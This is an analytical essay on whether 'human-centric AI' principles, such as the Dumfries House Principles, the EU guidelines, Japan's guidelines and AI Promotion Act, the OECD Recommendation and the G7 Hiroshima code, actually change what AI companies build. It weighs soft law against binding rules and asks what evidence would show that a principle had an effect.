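# Does "human-centric AI" constrain what gets built?

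## What does "human-centric AI" mean, and what would count as a constraint?

Human-centric AI is a policy label for AI that serves people and respects their dignity, rights and control over the technology. Japan, the European Union, the G7 and the OECD all use it to describe their approach to AI. A close variant, "human-centred", describes the Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence, which a British charity published on 4 December 2026 and people from several of the largest AI companies helped write.

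The Dumfries House Principles on AI go back to September 2026, when King Charles III gathered leaders of the AI industry at Dumfries House, a country house in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that hosts discussions on international affairs, ran confidential talks on the wording through the autumn. *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists contributors from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, and from government, academia and charities.

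Three of the ten principles are hopeful: AI is an essential engine of human progress, and it can and should expand both fulfilling work and the education of young and disadvantaged people. Six are closer to duties. AI must serve human beings and the environment, and it should be safe, honest and transparent by design. Prudence with the most advanced systems is common sense. Power should be accountable, humans must remain accountable where the stakes are highest, and people should share the benefits and burdens fairly. The remaining principle extends the others from the digital world to the physical.

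Nobody checks whether a company keeps to the Dumfries House Principles, and nobody can fine one that does not, as the explainer site Thesis9 pointed out in *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026). Ditchley's stated aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system", and some of the participants count that as a strength. In The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, praises the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to questions about values. It is also unclear what the companies promised. Ghana's New Statesman reported in *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026) that the firms had agreed to the ten principles, whereas Ditchley's announcement says their people contributed to the text, which is a weaker commitment.

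Still, some parts of the text are more specific than others. Thesis9 relays a report in Politico that each heading comes with "practical implications". One fairly definite implication is that people should be able to appeal to a human being when AI plays a part in the most consequential decisions in health, justice, education and security. An outsider could check whether a product meets that requirement, which isn't possible with a phrase like "engine of human progress". Thesis9 also makes the best case for unenforceable principles in general: campaigners, journalists and regulators can quote them back at a company whose conduct falls short. This works only if someone does so and the company cares about the criticism.

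The King seems to think writing principles is easier than applying them. In ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), he hopes for "more rapid and practical implementation", with "little time to lose". John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, told Ditchley that for engineers this would involve being clear about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, testing and monitoring the system as it changes, and being ready to intervene when it goes wrong. Policy people call this operationalising a principle, which means turning it into something one person can do and another can check.

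The label is still spreading. On 24 August 2026, South Korea's science ministry announced seven national AI ethics principles, including human-centeredness (Lee, 2026, *Korea sets national principles for AI ethics*). These principles are not binding either, though the ministry plans sector-specific checklists that organisations would use to assess themselves.

### A design method and a policy label

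Designers were using a very similar phrase, "human-centred design", long before governments took up "human-centric AI". The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) describes the method in ISO 9241-210. A design team studies the people who will use a product and the setting in which they will use it, writes down what those people need, produces a design, tests it with them, and repeats the process until the design meets those needs. The method succeeds if the users can do their task.

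The policy label covers a different group of people from the design method. For example, the users of a system that scores benefit claims for likely fraud are the caseworkers. A team could follow the design method faithfully, sit beside caseworkers for weeks, and deliver a tool that they find quick and clear. But claimants never use the tool, and the design method as such does not settle their rights, such as whether they can learn of the score, contest it, or expect it to treat people of different ethnic backgrounds alike. Conversely, a system can respect every right and still be miserable to use.

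Writers on AI conflate designing around users with protecting people's rights and values. Yue and Shyu (2023), in *An overview of research on human-centered design*, reviewed the literature on human-centred approaches to artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI able to do any intellectual task that a person can. They use the term "human-centered design", but their findings concern dignity, privacy and autonomy, and they say little about studying users. They list three ways to develop AI from a human-centred perspective: build machines that mimic human thinking and so interact more naturally, build machines that extend human abilities, or build human values into machines. By the first, a convincing imitation of a person would count as human-centred even if it violated people's rights. Yue and Shyu acknowledge that there is no consensus on which values to include or how to integrate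 them into development.

The policy label is also loosely defined. In DataEthics.eu's *The EU Human-Centric Approach to AI*, Carolina Aguerre and Gry Hasselbalch observe that many governance frameworks now name the approach as their foundation, although no work has settled its definition. They describe the EU version in four ways. In law, it is the EU's risk-based AI regulation. In ethics, it is a set of values and seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including human oversight (an arrangement that lets a person understand, override or stop a system), privacy and accountability. As a policy direction, it puts human welfare ahead of an AI system's economic success. As history, it is Europe's response since the 1990s to the spread of digital technology.

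If "human-centric AI" simply means the EU's AI Act, then every system the Act keeps off the market counts, by definition, as a constraint by the label. Testing whether the label constrains anything requires keeping it separate from the law, then asking whether the label helped produce the law and whether the law changed what anyone did.

### How much of the definition could anyone check?

The closest thing to an official definition is in the glossary of the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert panel appointed by the European Commission published in 2019. The panel defines a human-centric approach as one that strives to make human values central to how people develop, deploy, use and monitor AI systems, by ensuring respect for fundamental rights, including those in the EU's treaties and its Charter of Fundamental Rights. The panel grounds these rights in human dignity and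 the idea that human beings have a unique and inalienable moral status. The definition also covers the natural environment, other living beings and the flourishing of future generations.

An inspector could apply the part of this definition about rights. The Charter includes rights to data protection, non-discrimination and an effective remedy, and lawyers have long experience arguing about whether someone has breached them. If a hiring system rejects women at twice the rate of equally qualified men, a court can examine that disparity. The four stages also help because they extend the inspection beyond the laboratory, and an inspector can check whether anyone monitors a system after launch.

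An inspector could not check the rest of the definition. No one has a measure of how central human values are to a development process, and the definition leaves open whose values count when they conflict. The moral status of human beings is a premise, so a developer cannot comply with it. Energy use is measurable, but the panel set no limit, so a developer could presumably satisfy the definition just by thinking about the environment. The definition also covers future generations, who cannot complain if developers ignore their interests.

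Even the checkable part of the definition was already law. The Charter binds the EU's institutions, and the member states when they apply EU law. It reaches private companies mostly through legislation such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Courts could enforce all of this before the panel wrote its definition, and the parts that go beyond these existing duties are vague. If the label has an effect of its own, it probably comes from what people later built on it.

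### From principle to binding rule

People can build on a principle in several ways, which can be arranged as steps that each make it more definite or harder to ignore.

1. A principle is a general statement with no test for compliance and no penalty, such as "AI must serve human beings and the environment" in the Dumfries House text.
2. Guidance tells practitioners what to consider. The EU expert panel's self-assessment list, for example, has a team ask itself whether it can safely abort an operation when it needs to.
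3. Reporting makes an organisation describe its conduct in public, as companies do when they answer the OECD's questionnaire on the G7's voluntary code for AI developers, part of an initiative known as the Hiroshima AI Process.
4. A contract clause binds a supplier to a customer: under Amsterdam's standard terms for buying algorithmic systems, the supplier must give the city information about how the system works.
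5. A technical standard sets out requirements in enough detail for an auditor to test them, as ISO/IEC 42001 does for the way a company manages its AI systems.
6. A binding rule is a duty or prohibition that a regulator or court can enforce, such as the AI Act's ban on systems that infer emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

Soft law means guidance, codes and recommendations that have no legal force. The rungs are only roughly ordered. A contract clause has more force between its two parties than a standard that nobody has to adopt, and a legislature can go straight from a principle to a prohibition. But the wording tends to get narrower on the way up. "AI must serve human beings" applies to every system without ruling out any in particular, while the ban on emotion recognition at work prohibits one specific practice.

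### What would count

A constraint is an effect on a decision, meaning that someone who would otherwise have gone ahead with a system did not build it, built it differently, did not buy it, or withdrew it. A new ethics board, a published policy or a training course is not a constraint by this definition, although any of them might lead to one.

There are four questions to ask about each possible example of a constraint. Did a decision change? Does the record mention the principle, or a rule derived from it? Could existing law, poor accuracy, cost or protest alone explain the change? Did the decision last?

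Suppose one of the companies behind the Dumfries House text sells a tool that helps judges decide on bail, and it adds a way for defendants to appeal to a human reviewer. Showing that this was a change requires evidence of the earlier plan, such as a specification without an appeal route. Showing why the company made the change requires a document that gives the reason, such as design notes, minutes, a tender or a court ruling. A document from the time of the decision is better evidence than an interview two years later, because a company that dropped a feature over its price has an incentive to remember a moral reason. Claiming such a reason invites the charge of ethics washing, which means using ethical language to look responsible without changing conduct.

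Even if the design notes cite the Dumfries House Principles, that doesn't prove the principles constrained the tool. Since 2018, EU data protection law has given people a right to human intervention in many decisions made solely by computer. A company that sells in Europe might have added the appeal route on legal advice and cited the principle because it sounded better. And if the next version drops the appeal route, the principle only delayed a tool without one for a year or so.

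Other explanations are often hard to rule out, especially existing law. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found that many British laws may already apply to AI systems, but that the legal landscape is "patchy and confused". The committee had heard about systems that profile prisoners, flag workers for disciplinary action and scan faces in public places. If a police force gave up face scanning, it might have been following equality law, privacy law or a principle, and the legal advice that could show which would probably stay confidential. Cost is a little easier to rule out. An organisation that gives up revenue to keep to a principle provides better evidence than one that cites human dignity when it cancels a failing project.

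The answers sort cases into three grades. A case shows a clear effect when a decision changed and stayed changed, the record links the change to the principle or a rule derived from it, and no rival explanation would have been enough without that principle or rule. It shows a possible effect when a decision changed and the principle plausibly played a part, but a rival explanation could account for the change alone, the record is thin, or the organisation soon reversed the change. All other cases have no shown effect, including those where the record credits something else. The Dumfries House Principles are in this last grade for now, as any text would be in its first days.

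A lack of evidence that a principle had an effect does not show that it had none. A principle works best when it stops a system before anyone proposes it, and those cases are the hardest to find. For example, a product manager might think of selling schools a camera system that scores pupils' attention, remember the company's principles, and never write the proposal. That would leave no specification, tender or cancelled contract, whereas a system that a company launched and withdrew after a scandal leaves extensive records. A search for cases will therefore mostly find occasions when the principle took effect late or failed, and will undercount how often it constrained what got built.

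We don't know how much too low the count is. The record is equally empty whether a product manager never had the idea or had it and decided that schools could not pay, so we cannot simply credit the missing cases to the label. Companies also like to publicise the things they refused to build, which biases the count upward. Interviews with developers about abandoned ideas would help, as would comparisons between similar organisations with and without a given rule. The undercount probably also varies across the ladder. A company's lawyers read a prohibition that carries fines before a project starts, so binding rules probably deter more than the record of enforcement suggests. It is harder to say who in the company would read a bare principle at that stage.

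## How has Japan applied its human-centric principles?

Japan's government adopted its Social Principles of Human-Centric AI in March 2019. Officials have since turned them into guidance for companies and a checklist, and in 2025 parliament passed an AI law. The seven years since 2019 show what the government asked of companies at each stage and what happened to a company that ignored the request.

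### The 2019 principles

A council of academics and executives drafted the principles. Osamu Sudoh, a professor at the University of Tokyo, chaired it. His deputy, Hiroaki Kitano, ran Sony's computer science laboratories and led a task force on AI principles at Keidanren, Japan's largest business federation. Other members came from Toyota, Hitachi, NEC, NTT Data and the Japan Medical Association.

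The Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* opens with Japan's low birth rate, ageing population, labour shortage and rural depopulation, and presents AI as a key technology for dealing with them. The goal is "Society 5.0", the government's name for the stage after the information society, in which AI, robots and connected devices are supposed to both deliver economic growth and solve social problems.

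The council names three values. Dignity means that people should use AI as a tool to live richer lives, and should not become overly dependent on it or use it to control others' behaviour for the sake of efficiency. Diversity and inclusion means that people with different backgrounds can each pursue their own well-being. The council explains the third value, sustainability, largely as a reason to use more AI, saying Japan needs it to create "a succession of new businesses and solutions" and to deal with social disparities and climate change.

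Seven principles follow: human-centric AI, education and literacy, privacy, security, fair competition, innovation, and a combined principle of fairness, accountability and transparency. The human-centric principle first prohibits uses of AI that infringe the fundamental rights guaranteed by the Constitution and international standards. The rest of its wording is softer. AI should expand people's abilities, and it is "desirable" to have literacy education and other mechanisms to keep people from depending on AI too much or using it to manipulate others. People must decide for themselves how to use AI, those who develop, supply and use it should be responsible for the consequences, and systems should be easy enough to use that nobody misses out.

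Under that last point, too little AI is a failure by human-centric standards, just as harmful AI is. The rest of the document also aims both to prevent harm and to promote AI. Under the innovation principle, the government "must proceed with regulatory reforms" to remove obstacles to AI. Companies should assume in their strategies that they will use AI, and everyone should learn the basics of AI, mathematics and data science. An official could cite the Social Principles in favour of a new system as easily as against one.

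The council wrote the seven principles mainly for legislators and officials. It expected developers and operators to draw up their own principles, and wanted countries to share the results in a "non-regulatory, non-binding framework". So the human-centric principle did not yet give companies much guidance on what to do.

### Guidance for companies

Two ministries wrote guidelines for companies. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications had already issued draft guidelines for AI research and development in 2017, and added guidelines on using AI in August 2019. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) produced Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles. Version 1.1 dates to January 2022, according to a timeline by METI official 飯野 (Iino, 2024) in *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について*. These guidelines were all voluntary, and companies faced no legal penalty for ignoring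 them.

In April 2024 the two ministries merged the three sets of guidelines into one. They have revised it every year since, and the current edition, version 1.2 of *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026), is dated 31 March 2026.

The Guidelines are for organisations, including public bodies, of three kinds: developers, which build AI models and systems; providers, which put them into products and services; and business users, such as a bank whose staff use a chatbot it has bought. The ministries want each organisation to assess the risk of its own use of AI and take proportionate measures. The Guidelines are not addressed to people who use AI privately or are affected by someone else's AI, although companies should take care of their interests.

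The ministries describe the Guidelines as "non-binding soft law". The only consequence they mention is that a company may lose business opportunities and find it hard to maintain its value if society considers its efforts inadequate. This depends on customers finding out and caring. Companies must still obey the laws that already apply to them.

### The human-centric item, point by point

"Human-centric" is the first of the common principles in the Guidelines, and the ministries treat it as the foundation for the rest. The principle opens with the 2019 rule that nobody should violate the human rights guaranteed by the Constitution or recognised internationally, now addressed to companies. The change of audience matters a little because Japan's Supreme Court held in 1973, in a dispute over a trainee whom Mitsubishi Plastics had refused to keep on, that constitutional rights do not apply directly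 between private parties. The ministries are therefore asking companies for something the Constitution does not directly demand of them.

The item then lists six sub-points. The last column of the table is a judgement about whether taking each request seriously might lead a company to drop or change a product.

| Sub-point | What the ministries ask of companies | Possible effect on a product |
|---|---|---|
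| 1. Dignity and autonomy | Respect both, in light of the setting | None that anyone could check |
| | When linking AI to someone's brain or body, refer to debates in bioethics | Little, since reading is enough |
| | When profiling people in areas that seriously affect their rights, keep outputs as accurate as possible, understand the limits of predictions, weigh the drawbacks and avoid inappropriate purposes | Alter, possibly drop |
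| 2. Manipulation | Do not develop, provide or use AI for the purpose of manipulating decisions, perception or emotions, or on the premise of unconscious control | Drop |
| | Take countermeasures against heavy dependence on AI | Alter |
| | Pay attention to uses that stir up bias or narrow people's options, such as filter bubbles | Little |
| | Handle outputs carefully where they may affect elections or community decisions | Alter how people use it |
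| 3. Disinformation | Recognise that AI makes convincing fakes easy, and take countermeasures | Alter |
| 4. Diversity and inclusion | Make AI easy for socially vulnerable people to use, through universal design, accessibility, education and support | Alter |
| 5. User support | Explain what the system does and help users choose, for instance with default settings, understandable options, emergency alerts and error handling | Alter |
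| 6. Sustainability | Examine the environmental impact over the whole life cycle, and consider lighter models or choosing a model to fit the purpose | Alter |

The rule against manipulation is the clearest example of the ministries making a principle more definite. In 2019 the council said only that education and other mechanisms were desirable to keep people from misusing AI to manipulate others. The ministries now tell companies not to build, supply or use AI for that purpose, which is specific enough that a product manager could cancel a project because of it.

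However, the rule depends mostly on what the company intends. Suppose a company sells an AI companion that learns when its customers feel lonely and messages them at those moments. If the company plans to influence their emotions so that they keep paying, it breaks the rule. But if it only trains the system to maximise subscriptions, and the system ends up sending the same messages, the company can say that it never intended to manipulate anyone. The phrase about unconscious control might cover this case, but the Guidelines have no regulator to settle the matter, so the company interprets the rule for itself.

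The profiling request could also change a product. A lender that scores loan applicants might test its system more thoroughly, or decide that the predictions are too weak to use. But the ministries give no accuracy threshold, and they leave the lender to define "inappropriate purposes". The requests about accessibility and user support are more practical, though good designers would do much of that work anyway because it sells products. A footnote on dependence suggests training staff in the limits of AI and having them think through the reasons for a decision before approving an AI's recommendation, which would change office routines more than the software.

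The ministries also publish a checklist that summarises the Guidelines for companies to check their own conduct. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *チェックリスト* (2026) reduces the whole human-centric item to one question out of nine. The question is whether the company, on the basis of human-centric thinking, is making sure that it does not infringe human rights guaranteed by the Constitution or recognised internationally. The question does not mention profiling, disinformation, accessibility or the ban on manipulation. Few companies seem likely to answer no. Its wording has not changed since the ministry's April 2024 checklist, despite two revisions of the Guidelines.

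Similarly, in the Guidelines' section on accountability, the ministries ask companies to explain regularly to stakeholders how they are following the principles. Their examples of what to report under "human-centric" are how the company considers disinformation and how it ensures diversity, inclusion, user support and sustainability. The examples don't include dignity or manipulation, the two sub-points most likely to stop a product.

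The ministries made the principle more specific in the Guidelines, then made it vague again in the document that a busy compliance officer is most likely to fill in. This is an exception, since wording tends to get narrower as principles become rules.

### Do companies use the Guidelines?

It is hard to say how widely companies use the Guidelines. The ministries surveyed businesses on the subject and used the answers in the latest revision, according to their slides, *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (2026). Members of the ministries' expert groups suggested adding concrete examples of risks and countermeasures to help businesses plan effective measures. They also pointed out that the text was getting longer, and that small businesses and municipalities new to AI governance needed something manageable. METI planned a short guide to using the Guidelines, and the other ministry planned a chatbot to help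 people find the relevant passage, presumably because some small firms were not working through the full text.

Large companies do engage with the principles. The appendix to the Guidelines has case studies of how businesses govern AI, and the 2026 revision updated those on NEC, Toshiba, Fujitsu, SoftBank and NTT Data and added IBM and Amazon Web Services. According to the slides, the new material covers risk analysis, committees, internal rules and certification to ISO/IEC 42001. These arrangements may help a company stop a bad product, but they do not themselves limit what it builds.

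A high rate of use in a survey would not show that the Guidelines constrain what companies build either. Companies that answer a government questionnaire about AI guidelines are probably more likely than others to have read them, and a company can "use" the Guidelines by copying the headings into its own AI policy. Asking whether a company has changed or abandoned a system because of the Guidelines would be more informative.

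### The AI Promotion Act

Japan's parliament passed the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of AI-related Technology (the AI Promotion Act) on 28 May 2025, and it came fully into force on 1 September. According to *日本の AI 法制* (2026), a newsletter on Japan's AI legislation by the law firm network One Asia Lawyers Group, most of the Act's 28 articles cover what the state should do, and effectively only Article 7 places responsibilities on companies.

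Article 7 covers anyone who develops or supplies AI products or uses AI in business, including a firm whose staff only use a chatbot. The government says it also covers foreign companies doing business with people in Japan. Everyone it covers must try to use AI actively to become more efficient and create new industries, and must cooperate with national and local government measures, but there is no penalty for failing to do either.

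Using more AI is the only thing the law requires companies to strive for on their own initiative. This is consistent with the 2019 text, in which the council wanted companies to plan around AI, but the law made a duty of the half of human-centric AI that promotes the technology.

The Act introduces the limiting half of the principles indirectly, through a guideline. Article 3 sets out the Act's basic principles, which One Asia Lawyers summarise as maintaining research capability and competitiveness, promoting AI at every stage from research to use, ensuring transparency and taking other measures against misuse, and leading in international cooperation. Article 13 requires the state to prepare a guideline on the proper conduct of AI research and use. The AI Strategic Headquarters, made up of all the cabinet ministers under the prime minister, adopted that guideline on 19 December 2025. It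 draws on the Social Principles and lists "human-centric" first among its ten considerations.

The December guideline also has five requests specifically for research bodies and companies:

- manage AI risks across the whole life cycle, with senior management involved;
- be open about training data and about what the system can and cannot do;
- guard against criminal misuse, and try to develop ways of marking AI-generated content;
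- have a plan for restoring service after a failure;
- take account of the people whose data the system uses.

These requests are useful, and the one about marking content could change a product. But none of the five is specifically about dignity, profiling or manipulation, and the guideline does not bind companies. The "human-centric" label is still not enforceable, even with a statute behind it.

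The Act also requires the government to adopt an AI Basic Plan. The cabinet approved the first on 23 December 2025 and the second on 14 July 2026, and intends to revise the plan every year for now. The plans direct the government's own policy and impose no obligations on companies. The first aimed to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. The second calls for organisations to rethink their work and decision-making from the ground up around AI, but it also says the government will keep reviewing the rules, including the Act.

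### Has the government used its powers?

Article 16 is the part of the Act most likely to affect a particular product. It requires the state to collect information on AI, analyse cases in which improper use has harmed people's rights, and give companies guidance, advice or information based on its findings. One Asia Lawyers point out that the drafters chose "shall" rather than "may" for these measures. Press reports suggest that officials might also name the company concerned. In attached resolutions, however, Parliament asked officials to protect trade secrets and not to burden companies too heavily.

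On 27 May 2025, the day before the Act passed, Toshiko Takeya of the Komeito party asked in a committee whether it contained measures against AI-generated child pornography and sexual images of real people. *性的ディープフェイクへAI法でどう対応するか*, a page on the parliamentary debate index 国会まるごとナビ, reports the answer from Minoru Kiuchi, the minister in charge. He said the government would rely first on the criminal code and the existing laws against child pornography and revenge pornography. If those laws could not easily deal with a case and people's rights were at risk, officials would investigate under Article 16 and give guidance or advice.

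Existing law does catch some offenders. In August 2026, News On Japan's *Man Arrested for Allegedly Posting AI-Generated Obscene Images* reported that Tokyo police had arrested an office worker whom they suspected of using generative AI to make obscene pictures from photos of real people, including girls in junior high school, and of sharing the results online. The AI Promotion Act creates no offences, so the police must have used another law. The arrest did not address whether the company that built the tool should have let it make such images, which is where Article 16 would apply.

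There is little sign so far that Article 16 has changed a product. One Asia Lawyers, writing almost a year after the Act came fully into force, describes guidance and public naming as possible consequences for a company but gives no example of either. The second Basic Plan calls for more nimble use of Article 16. Officials may have given private advice that a company quietly followed, which would leave no public record, but these documents show no effect of the Act or the Guidelines on any particular system.

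### The case for soft law, and the turn to penalties

In the *AI Guidelines for Business*, the ministries argue against binding rules on the grounds that legislation lags behind the technology, that detailed obligations might inhibit innovation, and that Japan needs AI to make up for its shrinking workforce. They chose instead to set goals and let companies decide how to reach them. The Cabinet Office's page on the Act, *ＡＩ法*, adds that Japan is behind in developing and using AI while many of its citizens are anxious about the risks. Officials also point to existing laws, and a government study group concluded in February 2025, before the Act, that these dealt with much of the risk to privacy, confidential information and intellectual property.

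Some evidence supports the argument that guidelines can be updated faster than statutes. The ministries published three versions of the Guidelines in two years. The latest defines AI agents, which act with some autonomy towards a goal, and physical AI, which acts in the material world. It also advises on building human judgement into such systems and restricting what they can access. A statute would probably have taken longer to cover these systems. But the record doesn't show whether companies changed their agents as a result.

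Existing law may also give the Guidelines some indirect force. In April 2026 METI published a handbook on civil liability for harm caused by AI, which distinguishes AI that assists a person from AI that a person relies on as a substitute. If someone sued a company over such harm, a court might well use the Guidelines to decide how a careful company would have behaved. This is an inference that a court judgment would need to confirm. If it is correct, a company's lawyers have a reason to read the sub-points as well as the checklist.

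Critics say that companies face no penalty for disregarding the Guidelines or advice given under Article 16. One Asia Lawyers warns companies not to conclude that they face no legal risk, since officials might name them publicly and parliament has asked the government to consider regulation if new risks appear that existing law cannot handle. But being named threatens only a company's reputation, and the regulation did not yet exist.

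By November 2026 the government had largely accepted the criticism for one class of system. Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) that a government panel had outlined a bill on 27 November to strengthen the state's authority amid growing AI-assisted cyberattacks. Providers of advanced AI services would be legally required to take measures against such attacks, and the panel apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind, according to Jiji. The government hopes to finalise the bill soon and submit it to parliament.

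An earlier outline from 18 November would punish companies only for failing to report or to obey an order, according to the news site 日本時事新聞 in *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026). It covers high-performance AI that people could misuse for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons, and would require companies, including foreign ones, to take safety measures and report to the state. Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, puts the maximum penalty at 100 million yen (about $628,000) for a business and a year in prison for an individual. Faisal also describes on-site inspections of companies whose safety measures fall short. The fine is small for a company the size of OpenAI, so inspections and orders might matter more to it.

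If the bill passes in this form, Japan will have its first binding rules for AI developers under the Act. These rules will come more from fears about hacking and weapons than from the 2019 principles. The company whose AI companion messages lonely customers would still have a guideline against manipulating people, a checklist that doesn't mention manipulation, and whatever consumer law already applies.

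## Do the OECD principles and the G7 code require anything of AI companies?

Japan also took its voluntary approach abroad. In 2023, as president of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, it launched the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP). Through that process, the G7 governments agreed a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code builds on principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted in 2019. Neither text binds companies. By the end of November 2026, however, 44 organisations had published reports on how they manage AI in line with the code. Those reports are a good place to look for evidence that a company changed a product because of a human-centric principle.

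### The OECD principle

The OECD wrote its principles quickly. An expert group of more than 50 people from government, industry, trade unions, universities and civil society met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, and the member governments adopted the result that May. The preamble to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls for policies that promote "a human-centric approach to trustworthy AI" and preserve "economic incentives to innovate". Like the Japanese council, which had finished its own principles two months earlier, the member governments wanted both to protect people and to promote the technology.

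The Recommendation has five principles for everyone with an active role in AI, including companies that build or use it. The OECD originally headed one of them "Human-centred values and fairness", and JD Supra's *AI Watch*, a tracker of AI regulation, lists it in nearly those words. In May 2024 the OECD changed the heading to "Respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values", with a mention of fairness and privacy at the end, and said it had expanded several headings for clarity. The text under the heading still includes "human-centred values" as one of several things that companies should respect throughout a system's life.

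The new heading is more useful to a company's critics because rights are the part of the label courts already know how to interpret. The text under the heading also lists some human-centred values, including non-discrimination, dignity, autonomy, privacy and labour rights.

Some of the OECD's requests would change a product if a company followed them. The OECD asks companies to build in safeguards such as "capacity for human agency and oversight", and to give people harmed by an AI system enough information to challenge its output. Since 2024, it has also asked that people be able to override, repair or shut down a system that behaves badly. A bank that uses AI to score loan applicants would need to explain its refusals and give its staff a way to overrule the score. But the OECD qualifies these requests with phrases such as "appropriate to the context" and "consistent with the state of the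 art", and the bank decides what its context calls for.

### What a government accepts

Only governments can adhere to the Recommendation. It is not legally binding, but the OECD describes its recommendations as a "political commitment" and expects adherents to "do their best to implement them". A government that adheres agrees to promote the five principles and to follow five recommendations in its policies on research funding, data and computing infrastructure, regulation, skills and jobs, and international cooperation. The OECD only "calls on" companies to put the principles into practice according to their roles.

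The OECD monitors governments lightly. Its Digital Policy Committee reports to the OECD Council on how they are implementing the Recommendation. After the 2024 revision, the next report is due by 2029, and later ones may come ten years apart. Between reports, the OECD keeps a public database of AI strategies and policies that countries contribute. The committee concluded in 2024 that governments were implementing the Recommendation and that it was a useful reference for national policymaking. This is evidence that ministries read the principles when they write strategies, but not that any company in those countries built something differently.

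One part of the Recommendation, its definition of an AI system, did reach binding law. According to the OECD, the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations all use the definition in laws, regulatory frameworks or guidance. In November 2023 the OECD redefined an AI system as, roughly, a machine that "infers" from its input how to produce a result, such as a forecast, text, a recommendation or a decision. EU negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act a month later, and the Act's definition is almost word for word the same.

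This definition matters to companies because it determines which software the Act covers. A model that learned from past loans how to score applicants is an AI system, while a program that only applies rules the bank's staff wrote by hand generally is not. The OECD therefore influenced which companies have duties under the Act, but the definition contains no values, and the EU decided what the duties would be. It would take separate evidence to show that the OECD's human-centric principle shaped those duties.

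### The G7 code

The G7 governments presented their code partly as a stopgap. In the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, they call on developers to follow it voluntarily "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". It has 11 actions, which in short form are:

1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, using both internal and independent testing.
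2. Look for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release.
3. Publish what systems can and cannot do, and which uses are appropriate.
4. Share information about risks and incidents with other developers, governments and researchers.
5. Adopt and disclose policies for governing AI and managing its risks.
6. Invest in security, including protection for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
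7. Help users identify AI-generated content, for example with watermarks, where this is technically feasible.
8. Prioritise research on reducing risks.
9. Prioritise AI that addresses the world's greatest challenges, such as climate, health and education.
10. Help develop international technical standards, and adopt them where appropriate.
11. Manage the quality of training data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

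Watermarking is the action most likely to change a product that users see. Most of the others concern testing, paperwork and research, although testing can lead a company to delay a release. The G7 names serious risks to test for, including help with biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and models that copy themselves.

The human-centric label appears twice in the code. In the introduction, the G7 wants companies to respect the rule of law, human rights, due process, diversity, fairness, democracy and "human-centricity". The code doesn't define human-centricity, and it's hard to think of a system that would respect all the other values and fail on that one alone. Under the ninth action, companies should prioritise "trustworthy and human-centric AI" and support education in digital skills. A company could probably satisfy this action by paying for school workshops. Here, as in Japan's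 2025 law, the label is attached to doing more with AI.

The G7 code comes closest to a prohibition in its introduction, just after it mentions "human-centricity". The G7 tells companies that they "should not develop or deploy advanced AI systems" if doing so would weaken democracy, help terrorists or criminals, seriously harm particular people or communities, or create substantial dangers to safety, security or human rights. It calls such uses "not acceptable". This language is stronger than anything in the OECD principles, and a developer who took it literally might have to cancel a model.

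Under the G7 code, the developer decides whether a risk is substantial. Suppose a company trains a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. Criminals could use it to break into hospitals, and the hospitals could use it to find the flaws first. The G7 lists this ability among the risks to test for, but accepts in the same sentence that it could have useful defensive applications and "might be appropriate to include in a system". The company could release the model or withhold it and comply with the code either way.

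Some companies had also promised much of this already. Inflection AI, a Californian start-up, welcomed the code in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* because it built on commitments that AI companies had made at the White House in July 2023. If one of those companies tests its models before release, it may be keeping a promise it made before the code existed.

### How companies report

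In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 governments asked the OECD to find ways of monitoring companies' "voluntary adoption" of the code, in the words of the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The OECD drafted a questionnaire with help from companies and researchers, piloted it that summer and launched it in February 2025.

An organisation that wants to take part fills in the questionnaire and attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. The first version had 39 questions under seven themes:

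- identifying and evaluating risks;
- managing risks and securing information;
- publishing information about advanced systems;
- governing the organisation and handling incidents;
- marking AI-generated content;
- investing in safety research;
- "advancing human and global interests".

OECD staff then check that the organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* states that staff "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". The OECD publishes the report in full and displays the organisation's name and logo under the "HAIP Brand", with a warning that this is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance.

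The only firm requirements apply to organisations that volunteer, and they concern reporting. Participants must answer every question and report again at least every 12 months. The OECD may delist a participant, which means removing it from a web page, if it fails to do so or if its conduct turns out not to match its report. OECD staff don't verify the reports, so someone else, such as a customer, a journalist or a former employee, would have to discover the mismatch.

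A false report could cause a company more trouble under national law. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and shareholders can sue over misleading statements. This is the best argument that a voluntary report could come to bind the company that wrote it, but it applies only if the report makes claims specific enough to be false.

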